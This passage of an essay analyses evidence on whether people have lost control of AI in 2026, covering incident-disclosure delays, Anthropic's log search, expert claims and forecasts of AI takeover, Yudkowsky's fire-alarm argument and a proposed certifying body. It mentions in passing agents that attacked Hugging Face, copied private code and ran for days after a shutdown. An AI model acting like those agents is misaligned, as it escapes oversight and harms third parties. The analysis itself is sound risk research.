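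The longer incidents take to become public, the less a lack of reports should reassure anyone. The cases in the table became public between about ten days and eight months after they happened. Suppose half of all incidents become public within three months, half of the rest in the next three, and so on. Then about 21 percent are public after one month and 94 percent after a year. A lack of reports should therefore cut the odds that an incident happened a month ago by only about a fifth, but the odds that one happened a year ago by 94 percent.

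Even that is too optimistic, because those delays come only from incidents that did surface. Nobody knows what share of incidents never become public, but if it is a third, a year of silence cuts the odds by about 62 percent. Without the first disclosure, the other known cases might still be undiscovered. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had gone public, and it found the January case only while preparing files for METR.

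A severe loss of control would be harder to overlook than these incidents if it did visible damage. A company that could not shut down a model would have trouble hiding that from its staff, its cloud providers and eventually its customers. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence against a visible disaster than against a system that behaves normally while it spreads, or a gradual loss of control in which nobody breaks a rule and there is nothing to report.

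A lack of reported incidents is also stronger evidence after a thorough search. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than an absence of news, at least for Anthropic's models and for whatever the logs recorded, although it relies on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by another.

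## Expert declarations, surveys and forecasts

The people who run AI companies have seen unreleased models and internal records, so their opinions might reflect information that isn't public. In 2026, several of them announced that the singularity had begun or was close, but other experts said this was nonsense.

### Past it, in it or on the eve of it

Sam Altman has taken three positions on the singularity in eighteen months. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon". On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, he said that we were in the singularity. In an interview released on 6 December, he agreed with people in San Francisco that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026). AI became much more capable over those months, so weaker evidence can't explain why he went from saying the singularity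 had arrived to saying it was near.

Altman probably uses "singularity" to mean a long transition. His 2025 essay says that the singularity "happens bit by bit". In the December interview, according to the edited translation in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he said the oddest part of living through the singularity so far was what it did to his sense of time. The title also quotes him as saying that we are on the eve of the singularity. Both descriptions can be true only if the singularity has no definite first day.

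Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI, has said since January that the singularity is here. In late July he repeated the claim and added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The latter is true, but pocket calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for fifty years, so without a list of tasks the remark doesn't show what changed in 2026.

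Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was more careful. He closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, 2026). In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he had chosen provocative terms partly to make governments and economists prepare. He still expected AGI around 2030, or perhaps 2029. At Stanford in June, he predicted that people would recognise the foothills ten years later (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), which makes his claim hard to refute before 2036.

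None of the three said in these statements that people had already lost control of AI. In December, Altman asked for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still understand it and predict what comes next. He warned that things people can't understand "may also be harder for us to control", as the journalist Tom Sanders reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). Such a limit would make sense only if people could still impose it.

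### The denials

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of the executives defined "singularity", then tries several definitions himself. He argues that people haven't merged with machines through brain implants and can still see some way into the future. He also argues that AI hasn't far surpassed every human expert, since by his count it could do at most two of the ten tasks he had set with Brundage. Finally, he denies that technology has grown beyond human control, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to".

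This is the most useful of the denials because a reader can check each definition separately, but some of the answers are weaker than others. "Perfectly well" is too strong, given that OpenAI's shutdown in July missed a running model for six days. Marcus adds that greed is the main reason people don't switch AI off. An off switch offers little protection if competition means that nobody will ever use it.

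Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". He accused the industry of confusing the singularity with AGI, which he considers a long way off, and with uploading human minds to computers. He also said that the July attackers had obtained nothing confidential. He was wrong about that, since METR later found that they had copied private code, but the mistake doesn't affect his argument about the word "singularity".

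Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a two-part definition. People would have to lose control of the AI, and the AI would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. He thought the second part "didn't happen at all" in July, since the agents were trying to complete a task people had set.

Seth's view that people could identify a singularity only in hindsight seems to count against these denials as much as against the announcements. If nobody can recognise the start of a singularity at the time, nobody in July 2026 could rule out that it had started. But Seth also denies it because the singularity has to be "good at everything and change everything". Anyone can check today that AI isn't good at everything, so people can tell that a requirement is unmet even if they couldn't recognise the moment when the last one is met.

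### Who gains from saying so

Altman and Musk need investors to believe that AI will soon be extremely valuable. ABC News notes that the stock market and the wider economy now rely on AI spending. Hassabis was speaking at the end of a two-hour product launch. These interests are good reasons to discount an announcement made without evidence, but they don't show that it is false.

People's interests also don't reliably predict what they will say. Jensen Huang was running Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, when he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. In December, Altman called for limits that would restrict his own company, and said he regretted that conclusion. This makes his call more credible than his July remark, although common limits would restrict his competitors too. Marcus has a public bet with Brundage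 on what AI will be able to do, and a long record of scepticism to defend.

### Warnings about the next few years

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This is close to the strict definition of loss of control, and Christiano describes it as a future event.

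An OpenAI board member put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two figures are consistent if the risk rises after the first year. If it is 10 percent in the first year, it would have to be about 25 percent in each of the next two for the total to reach 50 percent.

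Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft. OpenAI is unlikely to have asked a board member to say this, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The comparison illustrates why supervision might fail, but it doesn't help identify when. The child can supervise the adult only while the adult cooperates, and might not notice if the adult stopped cooperating.

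In a TIME essay of 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a similar number for a worse outcome: a chance of about 50 percent that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he does not claim the figure is precise. He thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Companies already train for abilities very close to these. He expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. That piece also advertises jobs at Resolution, where he now works on alignment.

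In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects society. A hospital that could buy an excellent diagnostic system tomorrow might need years to change its procedures, training and insurance. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo.

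This is a strong argument about gradual loss of control. If AI gains influence mainly because institutions adopt it, the process will be slow enough to observe, and someone can record and reverse each decision to adopt it. The argument is weaker for a sudden escape, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside an AI company, on models the public had never used, and did not need hospitals or ministries to adopt AI first. Kapoor and colleagues might reply that an escaped system would still have to act through slow institutions to do lasting harm. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and it would help in either case.

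### Disputes about facts and about a word

Many of these experts describe the same facts in different terms. Hassabis called AI's part in building better AI "soft self-improvement", Altman called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" in a 2025 essay, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "first stirrings". The University of Sydney article described it as part of an engineering loop that people start. In all four accounts, AI helps and people are still involved. In August, Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computers.

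| Question | Positions | What they disagree about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI improve itself? | Altman and Hassabis: in an early form; Riemer and Peter: no | Mostly the word | Agreeing how much human involvement the term allows |
| Can people still switch today's AI off? | Marcus: yes; Altman, Musk and Hassabis have not denied it | Very little | Regular shutdown drills |
| Was the July attack a sign of the singularity? | Musk: yes; Crowcroft, Marcus and Jackson: no | What happened, and also the word | Company logs for the first, a definition for the second |
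| When will superintelligence arrive? | Christiano: perhaps a one-in-three chance within a year; Irving: two to three years; Marcus: probably not this decade | Facts, once they agree on a definition | Waiting |
| Will institutions slow AI's effects? | Kapoor and colleagues: yes; Christiano: not enough to prevent a high risk | Facts | Records of how AI spreads, and of what it can do without permission |

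Agreeing on a definition would quickly resolve the first question but not the fourth, on which people who have studied the same systems give answers that differ by years. They can't all be right, so it helps to know how well experts have predicted AI before.

### Eight thousand predictions

A 2025 analysis by the research firm AIMultiple, cited by Live Science, covered more than 8,000 predictions by AI experts, entrepreneurs and scientists. It combined surveys of researchers with individual forecasts. Some forecasters saw about a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human level within a few decades. Researchers typically expected AGI around 2040 and entrepreneurs around 2030. A few years earlier, before large language models took off, researchers had expected it around 2060.

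Averaging 8,000 forecasts cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not errors that all the forecasters share. If they all place an event ten years too late because they read the same papers and trust the same trends, the average will also be ten years too late. The shift from 2060 to 2040 suggests that the earlier forecasts shared a large error, but it doesn't show that the new date is right.

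The answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

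In mid-2022, an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts asked 738 researchers how likely they considered a scenario closer to the singularity. According to Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, 33 percent called it likely or quite likely and 47 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely. ChatGPT came out a few months later, so these answers are best read as what the field thought before its assumptions changed.

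### Todd's scoring

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Company leaders had the greatest interest in optimism but came closest to the truth, which makes it harder to dismiss them as salesmen. They may have been accurate because they had seen unreleased models. They also control some of what they were predicting, such as how much they spend and when they release a product. Their record therefore shows little about how well they would judge a loss of control, which they would not be planning.

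Todd's result also bears on whether the future has become unpredictable, as some definitions of the singularity require. Most forecasters erred in the same direction, so a forecaster who has underestimated the pace of progress for 18 months can try to adjust, though the adjustment may fail. Altman said in December that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics had foreseen in January what models would achieve in mathematics by the end of the year, and that OpenAI's own intuitions about its latest models were often wrong.

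Warnings about loss of control are much harder to score. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a takeover next year at 10 percent and another at 1 percent, and you initially think each is equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a takeover, your confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50 percent to about 48, because both thought a takeover was unlikely. Christiano's 50 percent estimate is easier to test. If you initially thought he was as likely to be right as an expert who gives 1 percent a year, three years without a takeover would lower your confidence in him from 50 percent to about 34, provided that development had continued as fast as possible, which was his condition. Irving's estimate has no deadline, so no number of years without a takeover can refute it. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody left to assess either forecast.

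### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that waiting for an obvious sign would be a mistake. He began with a psychology experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with only 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

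The students could all see the smoke, but they lacked common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, which often goes off by mistake, but the alarm creates common knowledge, so people can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but that people would always be able to argue about what they meant. He added that even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903.

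Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal test of a warning sign named in advance. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Yudkowsky's remark that, for decades, this was the problem people most often named as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Bauschard took this and other announcements of the same week as evidence that the singularity was beginning. Two weeks later, Altman still described it as about to begin, and observed that some people already regarded the year's mathematical results as just what models would naturally do. Yudkowsky expected warning signs to fail in this way, because people find them less alarming once they appear than they had expected to.

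The other events of the year did not produce agreement either. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Someone who believes that will see a warning from an AI executive as further evidence of a sales campaign, so more warnings from the same people will not persuade them.

But Yudkowsky's argument fits 2026 less well in another respect. In the smoke-filled room, people stay quiet to avoid embarrassment, whereas leading figures in AI and politics can now raise the alarm without losing their reputations. By late 2026, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation had told a theatre full of people that an AI takeover might be three years away, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a joint statement warning of a real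 risk that AI will advance too quickly for people to understand or control. Its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

The joint statement gives a different reason for inaction, which is that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Irving makes a similar complaint about the heads of AI companies, who, he says, "only want to do the non-unilateral things". Unlike a student who leaves a smoky room, a company that stops first falls behind if the others don't follow. It needs to know that its competitors will stop too. Common knowledge of the danger doesn't guarantee that, so an alarm would have to come with an agreement about what everyone does when it sounds.

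### A panel to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once tried to have a disputed threshold judged by people with no stake in the outcome. Under their earlier contract, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. On 28 October 2025, the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. The verdict would affect a lot of money, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or say what evidence they would require.

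In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so a finding of AGI would no longer end them. OpenAI had not declared AGI before the change, so the panel had had nothing to verify, and the new terms removed the panel's main financial purpose. Altman's announcement of the singularity three months later did not affect what OpenAI owed.

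The two companies could replace an expert judgement with a fixed date because they were only dividing money. Nobody can settle when AI escaped human control by agreeing on a date. A body that judged this would also have to work differently from the companies' planned panel, which would have acted only after OpenAI made a declaration that it stood to gain from. A company that had lost control of its AI would have a strong incentive to keep quiet, so the body would need to open cases itself and accept referrals from employees, cloud providers and victims such as Hugging Face.

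It would also need a published definition, chosen before the case arose, because the July attack gives a date in May, a date in July or no date, depending on the definition. It would need the legal power to demand complete logs from every company involved, which METR's investigators lacked. Members would have to disclose their investments and job offers. To estimate the body's error rate, two groups could independently judge the same past incidents with some of the evidence withheld. They could then compare their dates with what the full records show.

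A committee of the US National Bureau of Economic Research dates the start and end of recessions, which are gradual events, and it waits until the data are clear. It announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. A year's delay does little harm for economic history, but it could use up all the time people have to respond to an AI system that is escaping their control. A similar body for AI would do better to issue a dated certificate each time it watched a company stop its most capable systems. If control were later lost, the last certificate would give the earliest possible date of the loss. A company's failure to obtain a new certificate would also give people a reason to act before experts agreed on whether control had been lost.
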